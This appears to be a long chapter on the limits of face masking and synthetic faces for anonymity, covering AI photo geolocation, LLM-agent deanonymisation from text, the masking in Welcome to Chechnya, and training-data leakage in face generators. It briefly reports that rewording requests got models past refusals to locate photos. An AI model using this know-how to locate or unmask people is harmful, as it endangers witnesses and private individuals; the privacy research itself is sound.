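Most face-masking methods leave the clothes and background unchanged. Even MOSAIC, which replaces the whole person, keeps the room around them. A masked interview also keeps what the speaker says. Software can now use all of these as clues to the speaker's identity, and so can people who know the speaker.

### Working out where someone took a photograph

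In *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) measured how well AI models can work out where ordinary photographs were taken. They took 500 pictures with iPhones in and around six Californian cities, often posing in them as social media users would. Some show a person in a public place, some a home with nobody in sight, and some a person at home. Another 46 show the surroundings mainly in a reflection, an idea inspired by the case of a stalker who found a Japanese singer's address from reflections in her eyes.

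Each model was given a photograph and asked for the address. For comparison, 268 people recruited online also guessed. They could search the internet but had little experience with such puzzles.

| Who guessed | Gave a usable address | Median error | Within 564 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained people | 99% | 37 km | 6% |
| o3 | 81% | 5.5 km | 15% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 4.4 km | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 4.6 km | 20% |
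| GPT-4o | 13% | 0.4 km | 6% |

California's privacy law treats a location as "precise" if it places someone within 564 metres (1,850 feet). The last column counts every photograph, including those for which a model gave no usable address. The median errors are less reliable, because they cover only the answered photographs and Luo and colleagues also left out extreme errors. GPT-4o looks by far the most accurate by median error, probably because it answered only when the picture was easy. When the researchers reworded the request, GPT-4o gave an address for 74% of the photographs it had previously left unanswered, and 12% of those photographs ended up with a guess within 564 metres.

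A second test shows that masking faces does little to hide where a picture was taken. It used 50 Google Street View pictures of people in various American cities, with every face blurred. Without tools, o3 had a median error of 6.4 km and placed eight of the pictures within 564 metres of the true location. With internet search, its median error fell to 1.1 km and it placed 17 within that distance. Search may have helped more than it would with a private snapshot, because the pictures came from a public mapping service.

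The models used clues that few people would think to hide, such as the layout of a street, the style of its houses, the plants, the design of number plates and the bins. Covering one clue sometimes made the place harder to identify. In one trial, o3 identified the exact church in a photograph, but only the city once the researchers covered the church's steel cross. In other pictures, it still identified the right place from the remaining clues.

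Most of the photographs came from one American state, and Luo and colleagues left out private interiors for legal and ethical reasons, so the study provides little evidence about an interview filmed in someone's kitchen. The models were also less accurate on photographs of homes than on photographs of people in public. But the newest model in the study was GPT-5, and models have improved a great deal since, so the figures probably understate what a searcher could do today.

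A searcher who has a location of this kind still needs other facts to identify the person. In a city with 5,000 people per square kilometre, a circle with a radius of 5 km holds about 390,000 people, and one with a radius of 564 metres holds about 5,000.

### What belongings and clothes add

A picture of an empty room can supply some of those facts. *Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization with Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Aufschläger, Folz and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which AI models inferred private attributes with up to 76.4% accuracy from photographs with no people in them. That figure is less alarming if it includes attributes that are easy to guess, such as sex, which a random guess gets right about half the time. The models' safety filters offered little protection, because with some requests the refusal rate dropped to zero.

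Clothes and bags can link two pictures of the same person even after software has converted the pictures to text. In *Following the Clues*, Aufschläger and colleagues had a model describe each pedestrian in a collection of street pictures with short phrases such as "black backpack" and "short black hair". They trained a recogniser on the descriptions alone, and it ranked the right person first 31.8% of the time on the supermarket pictures of Market-1501. A recogniser that used the pictures themselves did so 93.0% of the time.

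A harder test is to train a recogniser on one collection and use it on another, in this case CUHK03, which shows people on a university campus. The table gives the share of searches that ranked the right person first.

| Training and test collections | Pictures only | Descriptions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Market-1501, tested on CUHK03 | 7.1% | 12.4% | 10.7% |
| Trained on CUHK03, tested on Market-1501 | 57.5% | 25.9% | 25.8% |

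The paper presents the rise from 7.1% to 10.7% as evidence that descriptions help. The gain is small, and a different picture-only recogniser reached 9.9% in the same test. In the other direction, adding descriptions cut accuracy by more than half, although one sentence in the paper says the combination improved results both ways. The researchers attribute the loss to CUHK03's fewer and poorer pictures, which produced poor descriptions.

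So descriptions don't yet add much for a searcher who already has good pictures, but they matter more to one who has none. Someone who remembers a person's red jacket and unusual bag could search a published street dataset for those items, and replacing the person's face wouldn't prevent this.

### Identifying someone from what they say

Replacing a speaker's voice doesn't change their words, which may still identify them. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could identify people from text alone. The trial most like a masked interview used transcripts of 125 scientists discussing how they use AI in their work, which the AI company Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The researchers gave an AI agent with web search the 33 transcripts in which scientists talked about their past research.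 The agent proposed names for 11 of them, and nine appeared to be right. The researchers had to judge each match by hand, so they could not be certain how many were correct.

Scientists are unusually easy to find this way because they publish their work under their own names. A survivor of violence may have no public record that resembles her interview, but if a local newspaper or a court has described the same events, a searcher could connect that account to the interview.

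A larger trial tested 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed names, usernames and links from a summary of each person's posts, but kept details such as employers and interests. The agent identified 226 people and misidentified 25. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars. Lermen and colleagues warn that these people were much easier to identify than most users of pseudonyms, because people who link to a professional profile are not trying to hide.

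People are much easier to identify when they reveal more, so a witness who talks for an hour is easier to identify than one who talks for a minute. In another trial, the attack had to link users' accounts across different film communities on Reddit using only their opinions about films. The researchers set its confidence threshold so that 90% of the matches it named would be right. At that setting, it found 3.1% of the users whose two accounts had one film in common and 48.1% of those with ten or more in common.

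The attack also worked on comments written at least a year apart. When the researchers split each Reddit user's comments into an earlier and a later set, it correctly paired about a third of the users at a setting where 99% of its answers were right. An older method that compared which communities people posted in matched almost none of them. The real risk may be lower, because two halves of one account are probably more alike than a person's public account and a secret one.

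In all these account-matching trials, the right person was among the candidates. Lermen and colleagues also estimated that if only one search in 10,000 had a match to find, the attack would still find at least 9% of the existing matches, with 90% of its answers right. To achieve this, the attack could make only about one false match per million people who had no match. The test included only 5,000 such people, too few to support the estimate.

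The attack relies mainly on facts and interests, and less on writing style. An actor who re-records an interview, or an editor who rewords it, would therefore remove little of the information the attack uses unless they also changed the facts.

### How ordinary facts shrink a crowd

Suppose a masked witness in a city of a million people mentions her neighbourhood, looks about 35, says she is a nurse and describes being hurt in a bus crash on 4 March. The numbers in this example are invented.

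| What a viewer learns | Share of the remaining people it fits | People left |
|---|---|---|
| She lives in the city | | 1,000,000 |
| Her neighbourhood | 1 in 50 | 20,000 |
| She is in her thirties | 3 in 20 | 3,000 |
| She is a nurse | 1 in 100 | 30 |
| She was hurt in the crash on 4 March | 1 in 30 | 1 |

Choosing one person from a million takes about 20 bits of information (log₂ 1,000,000). The neighbourhood, age and occupation together supply 15 of those bits, though thousands of people share each detail. Lermen and colleagues cite an example from real data, in which the privacy researcher Latanya Sweeney found that postcode, date of birth and sex are enough to single out 87% of the American population.

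The searcher can also be wrong. If each of the four facts after the city has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all four are right is 66%. Viewers may misjudge the witness's age, or the film-maker may have changed her occupation to protect her. A confident searcher might then accuse another woman who fits the mistaken description.

Removing the date of the crash would leave 30 candidates, and removing her occupation as well would leave 3,000. Either edit could protect her more than a better generated face. It would protect her less from a colleague who remembers that she missed work after a bus crash, because the colleague doesn't have to search the whole city.

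### Removing the clues as well as the face

Aufschläger and colleagues built a context-aware system that tries to remove identifying details from street pictures automatically. It first replaces every pedestrian's whole body and blurs number plates. A model that processes images and text then looks for other details that might identify someone, and an image generator paints over them. The system checks the result and repeats the process up to three times.

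In 1,525 street scenes from European cities, the second stage found 1,107 details that the first had missed. Of these, 635 were markings on vehicles and 418 were text, such as rectangular signs. The rest included motorcycles with readable plates and windows that showed the inside of a room.

The masked pictures remained useful. Software labelled each part of them as road, building, person and so on, and these labels scored 0.877 for overlap with the labels for the originals, where 1 means identical. SVIA, an older system that also repaints buildings and roads, scored 0.478. The main drawback was that adding the second stage doubled the processing time to 134 seconds per picture on two powerful graphics cards, so a minute of video at 25 frames per second would take more than two days if the system treated each frame separately.

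It is less clear how much removing the 1,107 details added to privacy, because the study did not test whether it made anyone harder to identify. A recogniser trained on unmasked pictures ranked the right pedestrian first 62.4% of the time before masking and 16.9% afterwards. But that test used pictures cropped closely around each person, so it measured the effect of the new bodies, not of removing signs and vehicle markings. DeepPrivacy2 protected people better in the same test, at 8.6%, but its pictures were less natural. The study left to future work whether people would agree that the removed details were identifying.

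The system also misses private details. In another collection of pictures, where people had marked these details by hand, its image-and-text model found only 26% of the marked area, compared with 78% for a detector trained on similar pictures. Many of the details it missed were faces and bodies, which the full system handles with separate software.

The system deliberately keeps traffic signs because they are public information. That is reasonable for a pedestrian whose location is no secret, but for a witness in hiding, a sign that reveals her town could be the most dangerous thing in the picture. Luo and colleagues found that models often use the text on signs to locate photographs. Users can change the system's instructions about what to remove, but someone must first work out what the person is hiding and from whom.

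### How *Welcome to Chechnya* hid its subjects

The makers of *Welcome to Chechnya* checked for identifying details by asking the people in the film. The director, David France, had filmed them on the condition that he return with the masked scenes for their approval. According to VFX Voice's *Unveiling the Truth About the LGBTQ Purge in Welcome to Chechnya* (2021), these reviews exposed dangers that the film-makers could not have seen. One jacket had been a gift, so whoever gave it might recognise it. The writing on a shirt and a piece of jewellery that had been in a family for generations were also risks. One man's head shape was distinctive enough to give him away even with a new face.

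The team changed these details and disguised the places. It replaced features of rooms that suggested a particular city or country, and often changed the view from a window to one of another country. Kaufman, in an article also called *Welcome to Chechnya*, adds that the team removed kitchen and bathroom products from scenes in safe houses outside Russia. A brand of washing-up liquid can show which country a person has fled to, even though it doesn't reveal who she is.

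France first tried to hide faces by turning people into cartoons and then enlarging features such as their noses. In befores & afters' *How 'Welcome to Chechnya' used A.I. and machine learning techniques to mask* (2021), he recalls that this made people easier to recognise because it drew attention to the noses, foreheads and ears that a mother would know. Altering the voices electronically also failed. France told Thomson that the results "just sounded like machines", so he had the speech re-recorded.

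The final masks took nearly a year to make. Screen Daily reports that they cover 23 people, one more than Thomson's count, in over 400 shots. A leak of the unmasked footage would have made every mask useless, so the team kept that footage on encrypted drives and edited it on computers that had never been connected to the internet.

### What the viewer study tested

France worried that the swapped faces would unsettle viewers and keep them from sympathising with the people in the film. He took the problem to Thalia Wheatley, a psychologist at Dartmouth College, who ran the student trial that Thomson describes. Dartmouth's *Thalia Wheatley's Lab Helps Film Disguise Persecuted Activists* (2020) says that she and a graduate student, Chris Welker, showed the students four versions of a clip from the film.

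Heilweil (2020) reports in *How deepfakes could actually do some good* that the cartoon-like version did worst. Wheatley suspects that the version with the subjects' real eyes failed because viewers' brains could not reconcile those eyes with another person's face. Replacing the whole face, including the eyes, worked best. France says it even scored slightly higher for empathy than an unmasked face.

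The study therefore answered France's question to Wheatley, which was about viewers' feelings. The published accounts describe no test of whether anyone could identify the masked people. The students were strangers to the subjects, so they could not have recognised them anyway. The study was also not fully independent of the film, since Wheatley (2023) lists France and the film's producer, Alice Henty, as co-authors on the resulting paper.

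### Would their mothers have recognised them?

There are good reasons to doubt that France could keep his promise about mothers. The visual effects supervisor, Ryan Laney, told Heilweil that he wanted to preserve "100 percent of the motion" in each face. He also told VFX Voice that the team looked for volunteers whose jawlines and general build matched those of the people they were hiding. This made the new faces fit naturally, but it also kept the disguise close to the original in ways a relative might notice.

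The moving-dot experiments that Hanisch and colleagues cite suggest that relatives can use such clues, but they don't show how often a mother would recognize her child despite a complete face swap and another person's voice. The new face may well mislead her, particularly if she has no reason to expect her child in the film.

The context-aware system has the same weakness because it keeps a person's pose and build. Aufschläger and colleagues acknowledge that acquaintances may still recognise someone from these, but they tested only recognition by software.

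A film-maker could test this without endangering a witness by filming 20 volunteers from one workplace, masking them and showing the clips to their colleagues, mixed with masked clips of strangers. The clips of strangers would show how often people wrongly think they recognise someone. Repeating the test with changed clothes, and again with changed stories, would show which precaution helps more.

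Some people in *Welcome to Chechnya* may be at greater risk from the stories they tell than from their images. Thomson writes that the young woman whose father is an official also says her uncle threatened to expose her unless she had sex with him. If the film tells this as it happened, her uncle could recognise her from the account alone. A face or voice mask can't prevent that, and changing the story enough to keep him from recognising it might have removed the reason for telling it.

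Even if her uncle knew at once who was speaking, the false view from the window could still keep him from learning where she was, and the mask could leave him with little proof to show anyone else. The changes to the setting may therefore protect her from her family more than the new face does.

### Later uses and known exposures

Laney then offered the technique as a service. Kaufman names one later film that used it, Jennifer Ngo's *Faceless*, about the pro-democracy protests in Hong Kong. People had already used simpler masks. Sam Gregory of Witness, a human rights group that works with video, told Heilweil that women had used Snapchat's virtual masks to hide their identities while describing sexual assaults.

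Gregory also asks how closely a volunteer should match the race, sex and age of the person they hide. A close match gives the audience accurate information about the witness, but anyone trying to identify the witness can use the same information to narrow the search. A film-maker who wants the greatest protection would have to change at least some of these traits and tell viewers they had done so.

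One man in *Welcome to Chechnya* chose to make his identity public. He had already spoken at a press conference under his real name, and the film removes his mask during that scene. The accounts published in 2020 and 2021 mention no one whom a viewer identified against their will. This is only weak evidence that the masks worked, because a relative who recognised someone would have had little reason to tell the film-makers.

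## Can an invented face expose a real person?

Face generators learn from photographs of real people, so a generated face can expose someone unconnected to the video or dataset where it is used. Occasionally a generator reproduces a training photograph almost exactly. More often it produces a new face that resembles someone in its training data, and it is hard to tell whether the resemblance is a leak from that person's photographs or a coincidence. Until recently, the usual measures counted many coincidences as leaks.

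### How a generator comes to repeat a face

To train a diffusion model, software adds noise *ε* to a photograph *x*, and the model *f* has to predict what was added. Its error on that photograph, called the loss, is

loss = ‖*ε* − *f*(noisy *x*)‖²

Training minimizes the model's average loss over all the photographs, mostly by teaching it what faces have in common. But if one photograph appears hundreds of times, the model can also lower the average by memorizing it.

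Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, showed that large models memorise pictures in this way. They took the captions of the 350,000 most-duplicated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training data and generated 500 pictures from each. A model that isn't reproducing a memorised picture should generate a different one each time, so they looked for captions that produced the same picture at least ten times. Among the 175 million results, they found near copies of 109 training pictures, 58% of which had a recognisable person as the main subject.

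That is about one success per 3,200 captions, in a search aimed at the pictures most likely to be copied. Most of the copied pictures had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data. Imagen, a larger model, reproduced 23 of its 1,000 most-duplicated pictures and three of 500 unusual ones that appeared only once. The same search for unusual pictures in Stable Diffusion found no copies among 10,000. A photograph that appears once in the training data is therefore unlikely to be copied, though the risk isn't zero and seems to depend on the model.

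A generator can also reproduce a real person because its developers gave it that person's identity as input. A synthetic dataset needs many pictures of each invented person, so developers condition the generator by giving it an identity to draw, often as a face embedding. If the embedding comes from a real person's photograph, the generator may draw that person without having memorised any picture of them. *Not All Similarity Is Leakage* calls this identity-space leakage, to distinguish it from leakage of the training data.

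### Did the developers use this photograph?

In the simplest membership inference attack, the attacker measures a model's loss on a photograph and guesses that the model trained on it if the loss is low. But some pictures, such as a face against a plain wall, produce a low loss even in models that never trained on them. A stronger attack, LiRA, accounts for this. The attacker trains many models, some with the photograph and some without, and checks which group's losses are closer to the target model's. Nasr and colleagues tried LiRA on small models trained on tiny pictures of animals and vehicles. They correctly identified over 70% of the training pictures and wrongly flagged 1% of the others.

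Few attackers could repeat this on a commercial generator, because training even one large model costs millions of dollars. Cheaper attacks seemed to work on large models too, but many of the tests were flawed. Some researchers first trained a model further on a small collection of pictures, which it memorised far more thoroughly than ordinary training data. Others compared pictures used in training with unused pictures from a different source. *Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models* (2024) examined two such tests and found that general image software could separate the used pictures from the unused ones by their content alone. An attack could therefore score well by identifying which source a picture came from, without detecting whether the model had been trained on it.

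Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models*, ran a fairer test, in which the training pictures and the others were chosen to match. Their attack needs no access to the model's inner workings. It rewords a photograph's caption in several ways, asks the generator for pictures and measures how close they come to the photograph. If the model has learned to link the caption to the photograph, slightly reworded captions should still produce pictures close to it. On four versions of Stable Diffusion, the attack caught 14% to 18% of the training pictures while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. The simple loss test caught 1% to 7%, no better than guessing.

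Suppose the attack detects 16% of the photographs used for training, and a woman thinks it equally likely that a developer did or didn't use hers. A positive result raises the chance that hers was used to 76%. If only one in a hundred photographs like hers was used, a positive result is right only about 3% of the time. A negative result is weak evidence that her photograph wasn't used, because the attack misses 84% of those that were.

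Qi and colleagues' attack becomes more accurate, however, when it combines weak signals from many pictures. Given one used and one unused picture, it ranks them correctly about 66% of the time. With sets of 30 pictures, it does so more than 95% of the time. This would help a photographer who suspects that a company took her whole portfolio more than it would help a person with one portrait online. The test used general web pictures, not 30 photographs of the same face.

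Attacks on single pictures are still improving. *Probing Local Conditional Fit for Diffusion Model Membership Inference* (Cha, Murata and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that tests whether a different caption would lower the model's loss on a picture. The original caption already fits a training picture well, so other captions can't lower the loss as much. On four datasets, the method distinguished training pictures from other pictures better than earlier methods did. It needs the model's noise predictions, so it suits an auditor with access to the model better than a member of the public.

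### Did the generator learn from this person?

Someone worried about her privacy may care more about whether a generator was trained on any pictures of her than about whether it was trained on a particular one. Webster, Rabin and colleagues (2021), in *This Person (Probably) Exists. Identity Membership Attacks Against GAN Generated Faces*, designed an attack that tests for this without any of the training photographs. The attacker trains a face-recognition model on other pictures of the people he is curious about, generates thousands of faces and uses the model to match each face to the most similar person. If one person comes up unusually often, he concludes that the generator was trained on pictures of her.

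The test used a list of 8,631 people, only some of whom were in the generator's training set. The table shows the results with the stricter of two cut-offs, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

| People in the training set | People the attack named | Correct | Share correct | Share expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 69 | 17 | 25% | 0.3% |
| 220 | 49 | 37 | 76% | 2.5% |
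| 880 | 21 | 3 | 14% | 10% |

With 880 people, the attack was barely better than guessing. But including many people doesn't protect those who have far more pictures in the training set than the others. In another trial, the training set held 20 pictures each of 2,000 people and 300 each of another 80. The attack picked out 32 people, 18 of whom were among the 80. Guessing would have been right less than 1% of the time. Many collections of celebrity photographs are this uneven, because famous people have more pictures online.

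Webster and colleagues imagine a biometrics company that releases a face generator trained on its customers' photos. A rival could use the attack to find out which of its own customers also use that company. If a clinic's generator were trained on photos of its patients, the same attack could reveal that someone has an illness, even if none of the generated faces were recognisable.

Earlier that year, Tinsley, Czajka and Flynn (2021), in *This Face Does Not Exist... But It Might Be Yours!*, had looked for a more general effect. They generated 70,000 faces with StyleGAN2, a GAN trained on the 70,000 portraits in the FFHQ collection, and used five face recognisers to test whether the training faces were closer to the generated faces than to one another. They were closer to the generated faces with two recognisers and closer to one another with two, and the fifth showed no difference. With ArcFace,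 a threshold that falsely matched one in 1,000 pairs of real faces matched pairs of a real and a generated face at 6.6 times that rate.

Tinsley and colleagues interpreted this figure as the added risk of being in the training set, but it can't measure that because they tested nobody outside the set. They also used a setting that pulls generated faces towards the average, which could make those faces resemble everybody a little more. *SynthProv* (Singh, 2024) traces generated faces back to the training identities that leak most. This requires access to the generator, which developers may not give.

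### Searching six synthetic datasets pair by pair

Most people who use synthetic faces download a finished dataset rather than a generator. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2024), in *Unveiling Synthetic Faces*, searched six such datasets for leaks: SFace, IDNet, DCFace, GANDiffFace and two versions of IDiff-Face. They used one recogniser to compare every synthetic picture with every picture in its generator's training data, then inspected the 1,500 most similar pairs for each dataset by eye.

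Nearly every synthetic picture had a training picture that the recogniser accepted as the same person at a false accept rate of 0.01%. Such matches were likely even by chance because the search covered so many training pictures. SFace's generator trained on CASIA-WebFace, which has 494,414 pictures, and at that rate a face unrelated to any of them should still match about 49.

Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel saw that scores alone couldn't settle the matter. Among their highest-scoring pairs, they found three kinds that they had to throw out:

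- pictures of young children, whom both recognisers and people find hard to tell apart
- synthetic pictures that contained no face at all
- pairs that got a high score but didn't convincingly show the same person

A pair counted as a leak only when several observers all agreed. All six datasets contained such pairs, and in DCFace they were easy to find among the 100 closest pairs. Some were near copies, while others showed what seemed to be the same person in a different pose or light.

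This is good evidence that leaks happen, but it doesn't show how often, because the published examples can't be used to calculate a rate. The observers also knew they were looking at high-scoring pairs. A fairer check would have included pairs of real strangers who look equally alike, to see how often the observers wrongly agreed that those matched.

### Tracing a recogniser back to its data

Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues showed in *Have I Seen You?* (July 2026) that an attacker who has only a face recogniser can use its embeddings to identify the dataset it was trained on. They trained 11 recognisers, each on a different synthetic dataset, and then tried to match each recogniser to its dataset.

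The attack relies on the fact that training pushes different people's embeddings apart. A recogniser should do this best for the people it trained on, so strangers from its own training set should look least alike to it. For each candidate dataset, the attacker averages the embeddings of 500 people and measures how similar another 500 are to that average. He then converts the result, *x*, into a score that shows how far it lies from the results for the other datasets:

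score = 0.6745 × (*x* − median of the others) / (typical distance of the others from their median)

The dataset with the lowest score is his answer. It was right for all 11 recognisers, and by a wide margin.

The same method was much less reliable at identifying the real photo collections that each synthetic dataset's generator had trained on. In six of 11 cases, the lowest-scoring of seven real collections was one the generator had trained on. Random guessing would have been right about 16% of the time, so there does seem to be a signal. But seven of the 11 generators had trained at least partly on FFHQ, so an attacker who always answered "FFHQ" would have been right more often. Some of the mistakes may have occurred because the same celebrities appear in several collections.

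Borsukiewicz and colleagues suggest combining this attack with Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel's search to get from a working recogniser to real identities. The first stage, however, identifies only a collection. If that collection has a public list of names, the people on it can learn that a company probably used their pictures, directly or indirectly, but not whose face shaped a given synthetic picture. The attacker also needs pictures from a collection to test it, so for well-known celebrity collections, the second stage mostly leads back to photographs he already has.

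### The leakage that wasn't there

In October 2026, *Not All Similarity Is Leakage* corrected how researchers had been measuring leaks. Several of its researchers had worked on *Have I Seen You?* and the 2025 survey *Beyond Real Faces*, so they were partly correcting their own work. They repeated the older method on nine synthetic datasets, finding the closest real face to each synthetic one and counting a leak if the pair passed the threshold for an FAR of 0.1%. But they used five recognisers, and they also compared each dataset with collections of real faces that its generator had not been trained on.

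Datasets that weren't used to make the synthetic faces also appeared to leak. SynFace, for instance, comes from a generator trained on FFHQ. The combined recognisers matched 77% of SynFace's pictures to faces in FFHQ, but they matched 100% to faces in CASIA-WebFace and 100% to faces in WebFace4M, neither of which was used to make SynFace. The researchers call this phantom leakage.

The choice of recogniser mattered just as much. In a comparison of the HyperFace dataset with the CelebA collection, one recogniser flagged leakage in 0.3% of pictures and another in 97.4%, and a developer could have published either figure.

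Phantom leakage is partly due to chance matches in a large dataset. At an FAR of 0.1%, a face unrelated to anyone in CASIA-WebFace should match nearly 500 of the dataset's pictures by chance. Dataset size can't be the whole explanation, because the same face should also match about 200 pictures in CelebA, where the combined recognisers found a match for only 9% to 38% of synthetic pictures. Strangers evidently match more easily in some collections than in others. A threshold chosen on one set of photographs, as this one was, may therefore give a quite different FAR on another.

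### Measuring leaks against ordinary resemblance

The researchers' replacement, called Scaled Overlap, compares synthetic faces with real strangers instead of with a fixed threshold. For each synthetic face, they find the most similar real face and record the similarity. They do the same for each real face, looking only at other people in the same collection. Similarities are averaged over the five recognisers. The score is then

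SO = 100 × ∫ *f*ₛ(*x*) *F*ᵣ(*x*) d*x*, for *x* from −1 to 1

where *f*ₛ is the distribution of the synthetic faces' similarities and *F*ᵣ(*x*) is the share of real faces whose closest stranger has a similarity of *x* or less. In plain terms, SO is the percentage chance that a synthetic face picked at random is closer to its nearest real person than a real face picked at random is to its nearest stranger.

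In an example with three real people and three synthetic faces, the real people's closest strangers score 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50, and the synthetic faces' closest real people score 0.35, 0.45 and 0.55. The first synthetic face's score is higher than one of the three real people's scores, the second is higher than two, and the third is higher than all three. The synthetic face has the higher score in six of the nine comparisons, so SO is 67.

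If synthetic faces resemble real people exactly as much as real strangers resemble each other, each kind of pair is the more similar one half the time, so SO is 50. The formula gives the same answer because, when the two distributions are identical, it integrates *F* times its own derivative. The result is ½*F*², which rises from 0 to ½. A score well above 50 means that the synthetic faces resemble real people more than real strangers resemble each other.

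The researchers calculated SO for single pictures and for whole identities. For identities, they averaged each person's embeddings before comparing them. The table shows each dataset's highest identity score against a real collection used to train or condition its generator.

| Synthetic dataset | Real collection | SO for identities | SO for single pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CemiFace | WebFace4M | 93.3 | 53.7 |
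| SFace2 | CASIA-WebFace | 68.5 | 29.7 |
| IDNet | CASIA-WebFace | 57.1 | 26.1 |
| DCFace | WebFace4M | 45.3 | 27.5 |
| IDiff-Face | FFHQ | 38.8 | 21.3 |
| SynFace | FFHQ | 33.3 | 18.9 |
| SynMulti-PIE | FFHQ | 22.0 | 13.3 |
| Digi2Real | WebFace4M | 20.4 | 24.3 |
| HyperFace | FFHQ | 15.5 | 10.4 |

Only the first three scored above 50 for identities, and no dataset did so against a collection its generator hadn't used. SFace2 and IDNet have an obvious route for a leak because their generators learned to draw a person from a label. Each label belonged to a real person in CASIA-WebFace, so the "new" people are, in effect, variations on real ones. *Beyond Real Faces* points out that, for this reason, IDNet and SFace2's predecessor can't contain more people than their training data.

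In an earlier study from 2025, Borsukiewicz and colleagues used one recogniser and reported possible leakage in IDNet, IDiff-Face and Vec2Face. In the new study, IDNet is still slightly above the line, but IDiff-Face is below it. Vec2Face wasn't included.

However, a score below 50 doesn't prove that developers left a collection out of the training data, or rule out a few exact copies from it. HyperFace scored 0.0 against CelebA, even though its generator was trained partly on that collection. If 1% of DCFace's 550,000 pictures were perfect copies from CASIA-WebFace, its picture score for that collection would rise only from 20.4 to about 21.2, despite 5,500 leaked pictures. DCFace can therefore score below 50 even though Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel found convincing leaks in it by eye.

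### Real photographs inside CemiFace

CemiFace's score led the researchers to discover that the dataset, which was meant to replace real photographs, contained copies of them. Each invented person has 55 pictures, and those numbered 51 to 55 kept appearing among the closest matches to photographs in WebFace4M. These five files were copies of a real photograph that the developers had used to condition the generator. At five per person, about 50,000 of the dataset's 550,000 pictures would be real photographs.

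The inclusion of real photographs in CemiFace seems to have been a mistake. DCFace's developers had repeated one synthetic picture of each invented person five times to make the dataset easier to learn from. CemiFace's developers copied this method but repeated a real photograph instead. The 2025 survey recorded the repeated files as a labelling quirk. It compared CemiFace only with CASIA-WebFace, but the real photographs came from WebFace4M.

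The researchers then removed the five files and recalculated the scores. The picture score fell from 53.7 to 49, almost exactly the level of ordinary resemblance. That drop is consistent with one picture in 11 being a perfect copy, since the overall picture score would then be 53.6 if the rest scored 49. The identity score fell only from 93.3 to 89. (The paper prints the new scores as 0.49 and 0.89, on a scale of 0 to 1.)

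So even without the real photographs, CemiFace's invented people lie unusually close to real ones. If 50 synthetic pictures all vary around one real woman's face, an attacker could average them, as with the rotated avatars, and get something close to her embedding, even if each picture alone is no more like her than a stranger would be. He could then search public photographs for that embedding without having WebFace4M. Nobody has reported trying this, but it would test the danger more directly than any score for the whole dataset.

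CemiFace's generator was trained on CASIA-WebFace, but the identity score for that dataset was an unremarkable 44.4. The leak came through the generator's conditioning inputs, so a developer who checked only the training data would have missed both the photographs and the resemblance that remained without them.

### What a match means for one person

Suppose a face recognition system matches an AI-generated face in an advertisement to a real woman. The match could be a coincidence, or it could occur because the generator learned from photographs of her or nearly copied one of them.

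If a woman's only evidence is that a generated face matches hers, coincidence is the most likely explanation, because a search through millions of people usually finds matching strangers too. She can check whether the generated face resembles her more closely than her nearest real lookalikes do, and whether several face recognition systems agree. If real strangers score just as high, the match is almost no evidence that her photos were in the training data.

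One picture would not be enough to show that the generator was trained on her photographs. She would have stronger evidence if the generator produced faces like hers far more often than faces like those of comparable women, as in Webster and colleagues' attack. The best test would be to retrain it without her photographs and see whether the resemblance disappears, but only the developer could do that. A developer may also have used her photograph to train a generator that never produces a face like hers. She might object to that use, but no viewer could recognise her from the results.

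Of the three cases, a near copy is the rarest and the easiest to prove. If a generated picture has the same expression, stray hair and background as a woman's photograph, she only has to put the two side by side. A near copy is also the only case that can reveal something new to a person who doesn't have the original. This matters little for a celebrity portrait but a great deal for a medical photograph. Nasr and colleagues warn that a model trained on sensitive pictures would probably leak sensitive pictures.

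Coincidence can do harm too. Nasr and colleagues describe a generated picture of Barack Obama that anyone would recognise, although it was not close to any training photograph, and note that such pictures can still violate privacy. A coincidental match could be worse for someone unknown. If a film-maker gives a witness a generated face that happens to match a shop assistant in the same town, a search could lead the witness's enemies to the shop assistant. Whether she ever appeared in the training data makes no difference to her danger. (Deliberate look-alikes also raise a question of consent, which belongs with requests for personas.)

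### Can developers filter out the matches?

Comparing each generated face with the training data and deleting those that are too close can miss near copies. DCFace's developers filtered their dataset this way, but Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel found near copies in the finished version. Vec2Face's developers discarded the 0.4% of samples that overlapped, but another team later reported that real identities remained.

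The threshold for deleting a face is hard to set. If a developer deleted every face that matched someone in CASIA-WebFace at an FAR of 0.1%, practically nothing would be left because of phantom leakage. A usable filter has to be looser, so it lets some real leaks through. It also misses any match that its recogniser fails to detect. In the comparison of HyperFace with CelebA, the filter would have deleted almost every picture with one recogniser and almost none with another.

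A filter that checks one picture at a time would also miss most of what was wrong with CemiFace. A better filter would average each invented person's pictures, compare the result with the averages of real people, and reject any invented person more similar to a real person than real strangers usually are to each other. It would need several recognisers and every image collection used for training or conditioning. Getting all those collections is often impossible, because many developers now build on general image generators such as Stable Diffusion, and companies often don't disclose what such models were trained on.

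Developers can also reduce leaks before there is anything to filter. Nasr and colleagues' results suggest removing duplicate photographs first. Webster and colleagues recommend using many people with similar numbers of pictures each, and stopping training once picture quality levels off. In their experiments, the attack kept getting more precise after that point while the faces got no better. (Training with differential privacy sets a formal limit on what a model can reveal about any one record.)

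Another approach is to use the faces of people who have consented. The photographers who licensed the pictures in FFHQ may not have asked the people in them, although the dataset is often described as the more ethical source because those licences are permissive. Microsoft rendered the faces in DigiFace-1M from 3D scans of 511 people who had consented. Recognisers trained on it reached 83.5% accuracy, compared with 94.7% for those trained on CASIA-WebFace, largely because its faces look artificial. Digi2Real makes these faces more realistic and raises accuracy to 88.1%, but it uses Arc2Face, which was trained on WebFace42M, so the process again depends on photographs of people who never consented.

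## Can a mask be certified as anonymous?

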